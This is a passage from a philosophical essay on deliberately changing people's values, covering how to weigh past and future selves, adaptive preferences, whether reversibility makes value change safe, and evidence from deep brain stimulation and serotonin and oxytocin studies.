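Each self in this sum scores only the life she gets. The method therefore ignores whether the changed woman would prefer her new life to the one she gave up. Pettigrew defends this with a case about two pills. The first comes with lemon sorbet and makes a diner love it, but he will love dark chocolate ice cream even more and wish he had that instead. The second comes with the ice cream and makes him hate both desserts, but he will hate the sorbet slightly more and be glad he doesn't have it. He should obviously take the first pill, because he will enjoy what he eats. Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" is always bad reasoning, whereas Harman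 thinks gladness is often useful evidence that a choice was best.

Pettigrew also thinks past selves can deserve some weight. He describes Blandine, who gave up time with her friends to practise music and study so that she could support herself as a musician, but then lost all interest in music and now wants to become a physicist. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her earlier values, because she now benefits from her earlier selves' sacrifices. He compares her to a student who considers her late grandmother's wishes because her grandmother gave up a great deal to educate her. A species could consider its ancestors' wishes for the same reason.

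### Whose scale, and whose weights?

The sum makes sense only if the −5 and the 30 are on the same scale. Utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit, so averaging numbers from different ones is like averaging Celsius with Fahrenheit. The changed woman's preferences could be represented equally well on other scales. If the new values used a unit half the size, the 30 would become 60 and the critical weight would fall to 15/65, or about 0.23. If their zero were 20 points higher, the 30 would become 10, and the change could not win at any weight.

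Pettigrew fixes the scale by comparing differences in utility. Someone who has become a police officer might judge that her liking for that life has grown by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind would fix both the zero and the unit. He rejects the alternative of giving every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1, because a man could then increase the value of his ice cream just by imagining a new and more horrible form of torture.

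A person might make such comparisons from memory soon after her values changed. Before the change, she would have to predict how the comparisons would turn out, which raises Paul's difficulty again. A child born with engineered values would have no earlier values to compare them with.

Even if everyone agreed on a scale, somebody would still have to choose the weights. Pettigrew shows that equal weights, which may seem fair, can favor submitting to oppression. Consider a woman with one past, one present and one future self, each with a weight of one third. By her present values, life under a brutal regime scores 0 and life after a modest reform would score 4. Working for the reform is worth 4 in total. If she instead learned to love the regime, her future self would score life under it at *k*. That option is worth *k*/3, so if *k* is above 12, equal weights favor it over working for the reform.

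Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that the chooser could give no weight to selves with impermissible values, and that she should usually give more weight to selves whose values are close to her present ones. But the first suggestion requires her to know which values are impermissible, and she can't learn that by weighting her old and new values.

The second suggestion fits the rest of his theory better, but it may not be enough. In the clinic example, suppose the treatment made the woman so easy to please that she scored her new life at 100. The change would then be the better choice whenever her future self received a weight above 1/7. Pettigrew expects a more extreme future self to receive less weight, which would offset the higher score. That depends on how fast the weight falls, and someone designing the treatment could keep raising the score by making people easier to please.

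Giving more weight to similar selves also leaves much of the decision to the old values. The new values count least when the change is radical, which is when people most need guidance. After the treatment the woman would be the chief executive, and she would probably put her new values first. Pettigrew admits that people whose weights shift over time can be exploited, like Omohundro's traveller who pays to go round in a circle, but he denies that this makes them irrational. He may be right, but then the weights do not settle the dispute between the two Gandhis, since each can set his own.

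### A wish that comes from oppression

Some cases remain troubling even though the old and new values agree. In *Brave New Love* (2014), Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu consider whether neuroscience might one day make it possible to change people's sexual orientation. They call for legal safeguards to protect children from such high-tech "conversion" therapy. They find voluntary conversion by adults a harder question, and conclude that it might be permissible in rare cases under strict conditions.

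Imagine a young gay man whose community despises gay people and has taught him to despise himself. He asks for the treatment, and afterwards he is attracted to women and glad he had it. His old values favoured the change and his new ones approve of it, so the two together support it however they are weighted. Like the preference of Elster's fox, his preference is partly explained by the lack of a better option, though the fox adapts without noticing and he would be adapting deliberately, with medical help. A doctor who relied on his request would therefore be relying partly on the community's prejudice.

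He might also think there is nothing wrong with being gay and only want to be safe. His request would then be more like handing a wallet to a robber, since he would be giving up something he values to avoid harm. That could be a sensible choice for him, and a doctor who refused might leave him in danger. But his consent would not be evidence that being straight is better. On a related point, Harman thinks that parents should not change a child's race or sexual orientation even if they could, although minorities bear heavier burdens. She suggests that this may be because the burdens come almost wholly from prejudice, and because making the change may seem to endorse that prejudice or surrender to it.

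### How the change comes about

The young man's case suggests looking at the process that led to a change as well as at the values before and after it. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes one such process, in which aspirants try to acquire a value they do not yet fully understand. As Ammann summarises Callard's account, they act on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good." Someone may want to appreciate fine cooking before she can taste what is special about it, or try to become brave before she sees all that is good about courage.

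Suppose a student enrols in a music class because she suspects she is missing something. At first the music bores her and she has to make herself listen. As she learns to hear how a piece fits together, she gains better reasons to continue, though she may discover that her suspicion was wrong. She does not need to know at the start exactly what she will come to value, which partly answers Paul. Her approval at the end is better evidence than that of someone who has taken a drug, or of the fox who decides the grapes are sour, because it depends on what she has learned about music.

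Ammann distinguishes more broadly between legitimate and illegitimate value change. One person may become a pacifist after years of reading and argument, and another because a cult kept him hungry and isolated until he agreed. A plausible test of legitimacy is whether people understand what is happening to them, can hear objections, and can stop or turn back if the objections persuade them. The young man in the hostile community could fail this test before any doctor is involved, if everyone he knows has told him the same thing all his life.

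A good process does not guarantee a good result. An honest and thoughtful student might reason his way to cruel values, and a head injury might make a bully gentle. The process matters mainly because it affects how much to trust the changed person's opinion of the change. The student has at least considered objections to his new values, whereas the former bully approves of gentleness because of his injury and not because he learned anything about it.

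A deliberate technical change that installed a finished value at once would be unlikely to meet Callard's standard. A pill that made someone love music overnight would skip the listening that gives an aspirant her reasons. The change might still be legitimate in Ammann's sense if the person knew what the pill did and freely chose to take it. Making the change gradual would not be enough to make it an aspiration, since Alexander's Gandhi also changes in small steps but learns nothing from the pills.

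Technology has a better chance if it helps people learn and lets them draw their own conclusions. Suppose a man wants to be more compassionate but panics around anyone in pain. A drug that calmed him might let him sit with the sick and listen to them, and he might come to care about them because of what he saw and heard. The drug would help him much as coffee helps a music student stay awake at a concert. He would also need to be able to decide he had been wrong, so a drug that made him uncritical as well as calm would spoil the process.

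Heritable changes are harder to judge, because a child cannot aspire to a value before birth. But nobody chooses their ordinary genes or early upbringing either, so it would be unfair to condemn engineered values only because the child didn't choose them. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. A reasonable minimum is that the child should be able to examine the value when grown and reject it, as the children of pacifists sometimes do.

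## Does being able to undo a change make it safe?

Going back to earlier values takes more than a technique for reversing the change. If people could always go back, it would matter less whose values were used to judge a change, because they could try the new values for a while and return to the old ones if things went badly.

Suppose a surgeon who operates on badly injured children takes a drug that removes her pity, because pity makes her hands shake. She plans to take an antidote after a year. The antidote may fail. Even if it would work, she may no longer want it, since someone without pity is unlikely to miss it. Her husband could slip it into her coffee, but he would be drugging a competent adult who had refused. And if she left her mother to die alone during that year, the antidote would make her regret it but wouldn't undo it.

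Reversal is therefore safe only if a method of restoring the old values exists, someone uses it, that person is entitled to use it, and what the changed person did or lost in the meantime can be repaired. When doctors and engineers call something reversible, they usually mean only that a method exists, and better technology helps mainly with that requirement. Even with a perfect antidote, the surgeon would be just as unwilling to take it, and her husband would be no more entitled to force it on her.

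It is also hard to say who should have the right to reverse a change. If only the changed person may decide, people who are content with a bad change will keep it, but letting relatives or officials decide would also allow them to reverse improvements.

### Restoring someone who is content

Suber considers the objection that a machine's mistakes need not be permanent, since it could keep a back-up and others could restore it if an experiment on itself went wrong. He agrees in some cases. If the machine consented in advance and said clearly enough what would count as a botched change, restoring it would be permissible and kind. Others might also restore a machine that had made itself incompetent, much as people sober up a friend before he gets married or joins the army. Suber considers such damage a serious danger, because one misplaced symbol could leave a machine too confused to understand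 what had happened, let alone repair it.

The difficult case is a machine that is still competent and likes what it has become, although everyone who knew it is dismayed. Suber compares restoring it to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the Methodist would never have agreed to convert. That may be true, but the deprogrammers would be acting on the Muslim, who does agree. Suber allows that fraud or duress might invalidate his consent, so outsiders may investigate how he converted, but they may not treat him as incompetent just because they would have chosen differently. Suber claims that restoring such a machine would be paternalism and that having a back-up does nothing to justify it, though he does not claim that restoring it would always be wrong.

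The machine's approval doesn't show that the change was good, because the change may have been self-endorsing. But its approval may still matter for another reason, since people have authority over themselves however they came by their values. A man who converted for silly reasons may still refuse to let his relatives convert him back.

Suber's argument is weaker if somebody else forced the change on the agent. If a kidnapper had given the surgeon her drug, her later contentment would not excuse him. A rescuer who gave her the antidote within the hour would seem justified even if she protested. He would be much less clearly justified twenty years later, after she had chosen her friends and raised her children as the person the kidnapper made her.

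A back-up may even make it harder to justify intervening. Suber discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. Most people would stop him because he risks severe and irrevocable harm, though Suber reports that most of those he has asked would let him go on once he had been warned. If a machine has a back-up, the harm it risks no longer looks irrevocable, so its friends have less reason to stop it from editing itself. But if it is happy afterwards, they may not be entitled to restore it. In that case, they will have missed their best chance to intervene because they relied on a back-up they cannot use.

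How hard it is for a species to undo a change in its values depends on how many people have changed. If everyone has, there may be nobody left who wants to go back. If half have, the other half would have to change them back against their will, and might need a war to do it.

### Arrangements made in advance

Suber suggests several ways for a machine to protect itself before it changes, such as writing a "living will" that authorises others to restore it. He is unsure whether following the will would count as paternalism, since it would go against what the machine wants after the change but carry out what it wanted when it was certainly competent.

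A living will is most useful if the change destroys the agent's competence. If the changed agent is competent and tears the document up, two competent decisions conflict, and in medicine the later one generally takes priority. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, note that patients who are able to decide for themselves may overrule their own earlier decisions, so giving priority to an earlier one would require a new legal mechanism. The agent may also dispute whether the will's wording applies to her. If the surgeon's living will tells her husband to restore her if she becomes callous, she may reply that she has merely become calm.

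John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* imagines a society in which adults may edit their own minds and nobody may cure them by force. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), which MinibearRex (2013) reposted with a summary, Yudkowsky warned that in such a world a single failure of resolve can lead to a permanent addiction or a badly edited brain. As a partial remedy, Wright's characters can sign a contract appointing a guardian who may use force to keep them from harmful alterations. They don't need to list every bad outcome beforehand, because the guardian can judge how things have turned out. But a bad change may make the signer want to dismiss the guardian, and a contract that forbids dismissal may let the guardian block a change that she has good reason to make.

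Suber also suggests changes with a time limit, which would end without anyone having to decide. Some computers do this with screen settings, restoring the old ones after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new ones. This works because someone whose screen has become unreadable will not confirm. A person who is delighted with her new values would confirm them at once, so a time limit on a value change must not depend on her answer. She must also be unable to disable the timer or repeat the change.

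Even a change that ends on time can cause permanent harm. Suber therefore advises a machine to experiment only when it has no important work to do or cannot hurt anyone. He compares this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears before he listened to the sirens. The experience can also have lasting effects. Heroin wears off within hours, but someone who has tried it may go on wanting it.

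A machine could instead test the change in a copy of itself. The original could then delete the copy, keep both, adopt the change itself, or give way to the copy if it thought the copy better. That keeps the decision with an agent whose values have not changed. But Suber is discussing machines that are morally equivalent to persons, so the copy would be a person too. If the original disliked the result and deleted the copy, that might be murder. The copy might equally want to delete the original. A species would face the same problem if it first tried new values on a small colony. The colonists might turn out badly by everyone else's standards but be happy themselves, and nobody could simply call off the experiment.

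### A stricter protocol

A LessWrong commenter replying to Suber's essay proposed combining several of these safeguards. An agent should modify itself only in fully reversible ways, and something outside its control should always reverse the change after a short, fixed time. Once the agent has its old values back, it should study its memories and recordings of the period and decide whether to make the change again. It should never accept a change without a plan for undoing it. If copying is possible, it should also keep versions of itself from different stages of its life and let them veto new changes.

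Enforced reversal improves on a simple back-up because the changed agent does not have to want to go back, and the original decides with some knowledge of what the change is like. It is also the most plausible use of advance consent. At the end of a week without pity, the surgeon might beg to stay as she is and be competent to make that choice. But she agreed to a week, and she has built little in that time that depends on her new character, so her complaint is much weaker than it would be after ten years.

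The veto is less satisfactory, as the commenter realised. An agent with bad aims could propose a long series of harmless changes, each adding another version of itself to the voters. Suppose it takes a third of the versions to block a change. The original version can block a change alone when there are three versions, but not when there are four. The later versions can then outvote it and eventually erase it. If the original has an absolute veto, nobody can outvote it, but its values govern the agent forever, as if an adult still needed approval from their childhood self.

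The commenter also thought it seemed unethical to drag a twentieth-century human into the distant future to serve as a safeguard. That worry would remain even if the old version voted wisely, because it would still have to live among people less and less like it and have the job of disapproving of them.

### What the option of going back is worth

Economists have a theory of why being able to change one's mind is valuable. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development could not be undone and its costs and benefits were uncertain. If better information is coming, keeping the area intact has extra value, because the planner can use that information to decide later. Economists now usually call this option value, or quasi-option value.

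Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam is worth 50 if the valley it floods is ordinary and −40 if the valley contains something irreplaceable. The two cases are equally likely, and a survey next year will reveal which it is. Building now is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 5. A planner who waits will build only if the valley is ordinary, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, ignoring the year's lost electricity. The ability to wait is therefore worth 20, even to a planner who does not mind taking risks.

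An agent can try a reversible value change, see how it turns out, and go back if necessary, but the change may remove her wish to go back. The planner doesn't have this problem, because she will still want the same things when she reads the survey next year. The surgeon might learn that her patients now find her frightening, and not mind. She would then have no wish to reverse the change, even though she kept that option in case she learned something like this.

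A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a change is bad by the agent's present values, and *q* the probability that somebody reverses it if it is. A good change brings a gain of *G*. A bad one brings a loss of *L* if it stays, or costs *c* if somebody reverses it. By present values, the change is worth

(1 − *p*)*G* − *p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

As an invented example, let *p* be 0.2, *G* 10, *L* 100 and *c* 5. If *q* is 0.9, the change is worth 8 − 0.2 × (4.5 + 10) = 5.1. If *q* is 0.05, it is worth 8 − 0.2 × (0.25 + 95) = −11.05. The method of reversal could be equally good in both cases, and the only difference might be that the second change makes people glad they had it.

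Without reversal, the change would be worth 8 − 20 = −12. The option of going back adds *pq*(*L* − *c*) = 19*q*, so the change is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 0.63. *q* cannot be higher than the probability that the method works, or the probability that someone will want to use it and be able to do so legitimately. Even a method that never fails is therefore almost useless if only a contented person may use it.

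The value of *c* depends on whether the harm can be repaired. If the changed agent does lasting harm before anyone restores it, *c* might be 50 instead of 5. The change would then be worth 8 − 0.2 × (45 + 10) = −3, even if *q* were 0.9.

Using an average value of *q* is also misleading, because the worst changes may be the ones people are least likely to reverse. Suppose half of all bad changes cause headaches, with *L* at 20, and people reverse 95 per cent of them. The other half make people cruel and pleased with themselves, with *L* at 100, and people reverse only 5 per cent. The average *q* is 0.5 and the average *L* is 60, so the formula gives a value of +1.5. Calculating the two kinds separately gives an average loss of 50.5 per bad change and a value of −2.1. Someone who considered only the overall reversal rate would therefore accept a change she ought to refuse.

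### A treatment with an off switch

Deep brain stimulation, which doctors can switch off at any time, provides some evidence about reversal. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device in the chest sends a current through them. Doctors use the treatment mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease when drugs no longer work well enough.

Switching off the current is a good but imperfect way to reverse its effects. According to Meier and D'Sa, the effects can take a few hours to fade. Inserting the electrodes leaves scars, and there may be minor long-term changes in the brain. They think it conceivable that initially fully reversible effects could become permanent after long stimulation. Patients also remember what happened while the current was on, so switching it off never returns them exactly to their earlier state.

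The best-known case comes from *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a Dutch report by Leentjens and colleagues. Three years after his operation, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease became manic because of the stimulation, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. His doctors could restore his insight and judgement by adjusting the current, but no setting did this without making his movement so bad that he could not leave his bed.

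He could therefore live in a nursing home, sane and severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move fairly well. His doctors considered him competent to choose when the stimulation was off. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they arranged his legal commitment.

Switching off the current would have returned this man to his earlier state, but he would have lost his mobility and still owed his debts. He also differs from Suber's contented convert, who resists his old friends, because he chose the manic state while sober, after living through it. Once the current was on, he was no longer competent to withdraw his consent. His doctors could still have turned it down from time to time to ask whether he had changed his mind, but each time would have briefly returned him to the condition he wanted to escape.

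The case shows more about reversal than about values, because mania disturbs judgement and the man may have cared about the same things throughout. Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more authentic under stimulation. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that this is speculative, since it rests on her interpretation of the case rather than on anything the patient said.

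### When both states are competent

A disagreement between two competent states is closer to Suber's difficult case. Meier and D'Sa invent a patient called Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would improve her quality of life without removing the cancer. With it off, she feels better and is willing to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. In both states she understands the options and can weigh them.

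Meier and D'Sa propose asking such patients twice, once with the device on and once with it off. If the answers differ, doctors might follow the one given in the patient's usual state, or the latest one, or the earliest. They might instead record Ruth's reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or redesign the treatments until she makes the same choice either way. Each approach has drawbacks. Her usual state may change if her disease gets worse, and her latest answer may come from a state she has been in for only an afternoon. There may be no treatment she would choose in both states.

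Showing Ruth her own reasons from both states seems the fairest approach, although she can never judge between them from a neutral position, because the device must be either on or off when she compares them. A doctor might instead try to decide which answer fits better with the rest of her life, but few doctors know a patient well enough, and a relative who does may have opinions of his own. Meier and D'Sa do not say which approach is best in general, since that would depend on what makes a preference authentic. They do hold that a competent patient may refuse to have the device switched off for the comparison. A doctor therefore cannot use the switch to find out what Ruth would say in the other state unless she agrees to it in her present one.

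Asking twice works best when stopping the treatment for a few hours is bearable. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, doctors may use stimulation specifically to change the patient's thoughts. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes how suppressing unwanted thoughts can let people act more in keeping with their own desires. Switching off the stimulation would bring those thoughts back, and Meier and D'Sa warn that this could cause extreme distress or even put someone in danger.

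The safety of a reversible change also depends on whether it ends or continues by default. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, observe that most drugs wear off, so a patient has to keep deciding to take them, often when their effects are weak or absent. Stimulation is often continuous, and the patient has to actively decide to stop it, probably while under its influence. Similarly, a value change that lapsed unless the person renewed it would give her a chance to decide with her old values, whereas one that continued until she stopped it would leave her to decide with her new ones. A species that wanted to experiment would do better with a drug that wears off than with an implant that works until it is removed, even if a surgeon could remove the implant in minutes.

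### How often does stimulation alter personality?

The weight these cases deserve depends partly on how common they are. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions patients who became hypersexual and others who became more apathetic. But Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argued that ethicists had come to assume such effects without good evidence. They surveyed more than 1,535 articles and, according to Pugh and colleagues, found that only 12.5 per cent of first-hand primary studies gave significant support to a link between stimulation and changes in personality, identity or related traits, and that the relevant studies lacked control groups.

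The imbalance persists. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviews 77 publications from the past ten years. Sixty-five are commentaries, literature reviews and similar pieces, ten are interview studies, and only two are original articles with quantitative data.

Pugh and colleagues accept that the changes are relatively rare but think they matter when they occur. They also doubt that researchers can easily find out what causes them. If a patient's tremor improves and his personality changes only while the current is on, the current may have altered his personality directly, or he may have changed because he was less ill. Pugh and colleagues think the change matters in either case. But the cause affects what doctors can undo. If the relief itself changed him, no adjustment of the current will remove the change and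 keep the relief.

In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked people with Parkinson's disease before surgery to name the three characteristics they most feared losing. Their answers included kindness, integrity and humour as well as mental and physical abilities. The patients and people close to them rated how strongly the patients showed these characteristics before the operation and again six and twelve months later. Forty-nine pairs completed the study, and the average ratings went up. By six months, four patients had declined substantially in at least one characteristic, while 23 had increased substantially in at least one. The ratings from people close to them showed a similar pattern.

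This is fairly reassuring, and more relevant to values than most research on the subject, because the patients chose what to measure. Asking them beforehand also avoided judging a change only by what they cared about afterwards. But the study had no untreated comparison group. It was also designed to detect the loss of something a patient already valued, so the ratings could miss a new trait such as recklessness.

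Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, reported much more change. They asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, to look back and say how the patient's personality had changed since treatment began. Twelve patients thought they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, but several relatives thought the opposite.

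These results contradict those of Merner and colleagues less than they seem to. Scharfenort and colleagues counted any net shift in the answers about a trait, however small, as a change, while Merner and colleagues counted only large shifts in individual patients. The Swedish and Danish patients also relied on memory, typically after about four years of treatment, during which their disease had probably progressed. The disagreement about agreeableness is still interesting, because a man who has become more suspicious but thinks he has become kinder will see no reason to undo the change, and his wife may be the only person who sees one.

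The evidence suggests that large unwanted changes are uncommon. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* similarly describes personality effects as usually mild, transient and manageable. Someone with severe Parkinson's disease therefore has good reason not to refuse treatment out of fear of such changes. These findings are weaker evidence about deliberate value change, because most of these patients wanted to move more easily and nobody was trying to alter what they cared about. A treatment designed to alter people's values would presumably do so more often, and might be more likely to make them content with the result.

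### Descendants who never held the old values

All these patients had a life before the operation that they might return to, but a person born with engineered values has no such earlier life. Suppose people in some future generation alter their heritable genes so that their children will feel no jealousy, and their great-grandchildren regret it. To undo the alteration, the great-grandchildren would have to introduce jealousy in people who had never felt it. This might look like a restoration for the species, but it would be a new change of values for everyone who underwent it.

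Undoing the change might also be technically difficult. A trait like jealousy probably depends on many genes, each with a small effect. After several generations of marriages between altered and unaltered families, each descendant would have a different combination of the alterations. Records of the original genes would help, but no single edit would reverse the change in everyone. Changing the genes of adults might not be enough, since their brains would already have developed. The reformers might have to alter embryos and wait for another generation to grow up.

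Undoing the change would require parents to want jealousy for their children, and parents who lack it might find it a horrible thing to give a child. The founders could leave instructions, but these would carry little authority, because a living will expresses what a person wanted for herself, and the great-grandchildren never signed one. If the founders were entitled to choose their children's values, their descendants seem equally entitled to choose for their own children, and may decide to keep the change. If the founders were not entitled to, they did wrong, but that does not permit later reformers to choose for another generation, whatever the law says about editing embryos.

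The world would also have changed in the meantime. People who had never felt jealousy might have given up marriage vows, or never learned how to comfort a jealous friend. Children with the old feelings restored would grow up among adults who could not understand them. They might be unhappier than their ancestors, even with identical genes.

A species could guard against some of this by keeping part of its population unaltered. Those people could describe what the others had lost, and they would still want to restore it if it was worth restoring. But they would be in much the same position as the commenter's twentieth-century human. They would have to keep their children unaltered too, as a safeguard for other people. If those children were free to join the majority, the unaltered group might disappear within a few generations.

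The founders might do better to make the change mild and variable, so that some of their descendants would still feel a little jealousy and could argue about its merits. Someone would then be more likely to reverse a bad change, though the reform would be less complete. But the founders would probably be dead before anyone knew how the change had turned out, and the choice of whether to reverse it would belong to people whose values they had helped to design.

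## Can anyone check that a change did what was intended?

People who make a heritable change may not live to see how it turns out, so they have good reason to check it thoroughly beforehand. They need to check that the description of the change matches what people want, that the intervention produces the change described, that it leaves everything else of importance alone, and that the result will last.

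A change can fail any one of these checks while passing the others. Suppose the people tired of blood feuds ask their scientists for a drug that removes the desire for revenge. If most of the killings are about land, the drug may remove that desire and still save few lives, because the people asked for the wrong change. Even if they asked for the right one, the drug may not remove the desire. It may remove the desire but also make parents less protective of their children. Or it may work as intended for ten years, after which the desire returns.

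The second check is the easiest because the scientists know what they are looking for. They can give half their volunteers a placebo and see who still wants revenge. The third is much harder because the drug could affect almost anything a person cares about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have fifty values and that the drug has a 2 per cent chance of damaging each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it leaves all fifty intact is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the scientists test ten of the values and find no damage, the chance that the other forty are also intact is only about 45 per cent.

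### Losing a single value

Some losses would matter far more than others. In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly every human value but no dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another imagined mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky concludes that losing one value can make the whole future worthless, though he does not think every loss would. He adds that a lost value would not come back, because nobody would be left who wanted it.

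Yudkowsky's examples depend on a mind powerful enough to pursue its remaining values to the limit. A man who lost his capacity for boredom would still get hungry, and his friends would still invite him out. A commenter on the forum post *On the fragility of values* makes a related point, that something can be plentiful without anyone aiming for it, as carbon dioxide is today. So losing one value would probably make a person odd rather than make his life worthless. A species that could redesign its surroundings as well as itself would be closer to Yudkowsky's case, because over the centuries it could remove whatever kept its behaviour varied.

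The post argues that values are fragile when people first define them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. To see why, let *U* be a utility function that includes everything people care about, and let *W* be an extra taste worth between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises *U* + *W* will give up some *U* only if it gains at least as much *W*. It can never gain more than 1 in *W*, so its choice is at most 1 worse, measured by *U*, than the best one available.

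No such limit applies when a value is missing. Suppose life in a society is only as good as the lesser of its friendship and its freedom, and the society has ten units of effort to divide between them. It does best by putting five units into each, for a score of 5. If people stop caring about freedom, they may put all ten units into friendship, and their lives will score 0 by the old standard. Anyone checking for side effects should therefore worry more about a lost value than about a mild new taste.

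### One chemical with many functions

Accidental losses are hard to avoid because the same gene or chemical usually does several jobs. People with no working copy of the gene CCR5 resist most strains of HIV but are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves without noticing.

Serotonin, which carries signals between brain cells, is one of the chemicals most often proposed for altering moral behaviour. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, call it one of the most widely distributed neurochemicals in the mammalian nervous system, which makes its exact functions hard to identify. They cite an analysis of 175 samples, with more than 6,500 participants, that linked lower serotonin function to greater aggression but could not explain why the results varied so much between studies.

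Drugs that act on serotonin affect learning as well as aggression. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* describes a trial in which 32 people took the antidepressant escitalopram for at least three weeks and 34 took a placebo. The drug reduced reinforcement sensitivity, meaning that earlier rewards and penalties had less influence on later choices. A government that gave people such a drug to make them gentler might also make them less responsive to praise or to their own mistakes.

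Correcting a side effect may cause others. If scientists removed guilt to spare people pain, some might steal more. The scientists might then try to reduce greed, and find they had reduced ambition too. Each correction would need its own checks, and the final result might be very different from the change people had agreed to.

### Citalopram and the refusal to harm

Researchers have tested whether drugs can alter moral judgement, but only on a small scale. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett, Clark and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. There were 24 volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician. Each also took atomoxetine, which acts on noradrenaline instead, and a placebo, all on separate occasions. The study was double-blind, so neither the volunteers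 nor the experimenters knew which was being taken each time.

The volunteers considered dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In two well-known cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it towards a single worker. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are far more willing to pull the switch than to push the man. Citalopram made the volunteers less likely to approve of harming one person to save many, but only in emotionally vivid cases like the footbridge. The effect came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy.

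They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People often turn down offers of less than about 30 per cent, giving up money to punish the proposer. On citalopram, the participants rejected fewer unfair offers, although they judged the offers just as unfair as before.

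If the designers of such a drug wanted only to make people gentler, both results look like successes. If they also wanted people to resist injustice, the second result looks like damage, because people who punish unfair offers at their own expense help keep others honest.

The drug also may not have made anyone care more about victims. Siegel and Crockett suggest that serotonin may strengthen a basic tendency to draw back from anything unpleasant. They mention an experiment by Pastötter and colleagues in which negative emotions made people more likely to say that it was not permissible to harm one person to save many. But negative emotions also made people more likely to say no when asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm that person. People who say no in a moral dilemma may therefore be reluctant to approve of anything.

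A later experiment by Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, avoided some of these problems by using real electric shocks. Volunteers decided how much money they would give up to spare themselves or a stranger from a shock. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Psychiatric drugs can affect moral decisions about willingness to harm*, people on a placebo would pay an average of 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare a stranger, while people on citalopram would pay 60p and 73p.

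Citalopram therefore raised both amounts by roughly the same proportion, 71 per cent for the volunteers' own pain and 66 per cent for other people's. This looks more like a stronger dislike of pain in general than greater altruism. People who took a second drug, levodopa, which raises dopamine, would pay 35p to spare either themselves or a stranger, so they no longer put a stranger's pain above their own. An experimenter who measured only how much they would pay to spare themselves would have found no difference from the placebo and missed the moral change.

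Critics can also make too much of these results. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan worried that citalopram might have stopped the passenger Jasper Schuringa from overpowering a terrorist on Flight 253. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the dilemmas concerned harm to innocent people and often had no agreed answer, whereas nearly everyone thinks Schuringa did the right thing. The other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop the terrorist.

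### Oxytocin, trust and favouritism

The hormone oxytocin once seemed a more promising way to make people kind. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues reported that men who inhaled it handed over more money in the trust game, in which a player decides how much to give a stranger who may not repay him. Newspapers began to call it the "love hormone".

*Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (De Dreu, Greer and colleagues, 2011) examined whom oxytocin makes people favour. According to National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, 280 Dutch men inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo in a double-blind study. One test measured how quickly they matched Dutch, German and Arab names with positive and negative words. Oxytocin made them quicker to associate positive words with Dutch names than with foreign ones. In another test, 66 men rated the emotions of people in photographs, and oxytocin increased their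 tendency to attribute complex emotions, such as hope and embarrassment, more to Dutch people than to Middle Eastern people.

The men also considered dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one named person to save five nameless people. Those given a placebo were as willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name as one with a German or Arab name. Those given oxytocin were much less willing to sacrifice the Dutchman but, as Scientific American pointed out, they did not sacrifice more foreigners than the placebo group did.

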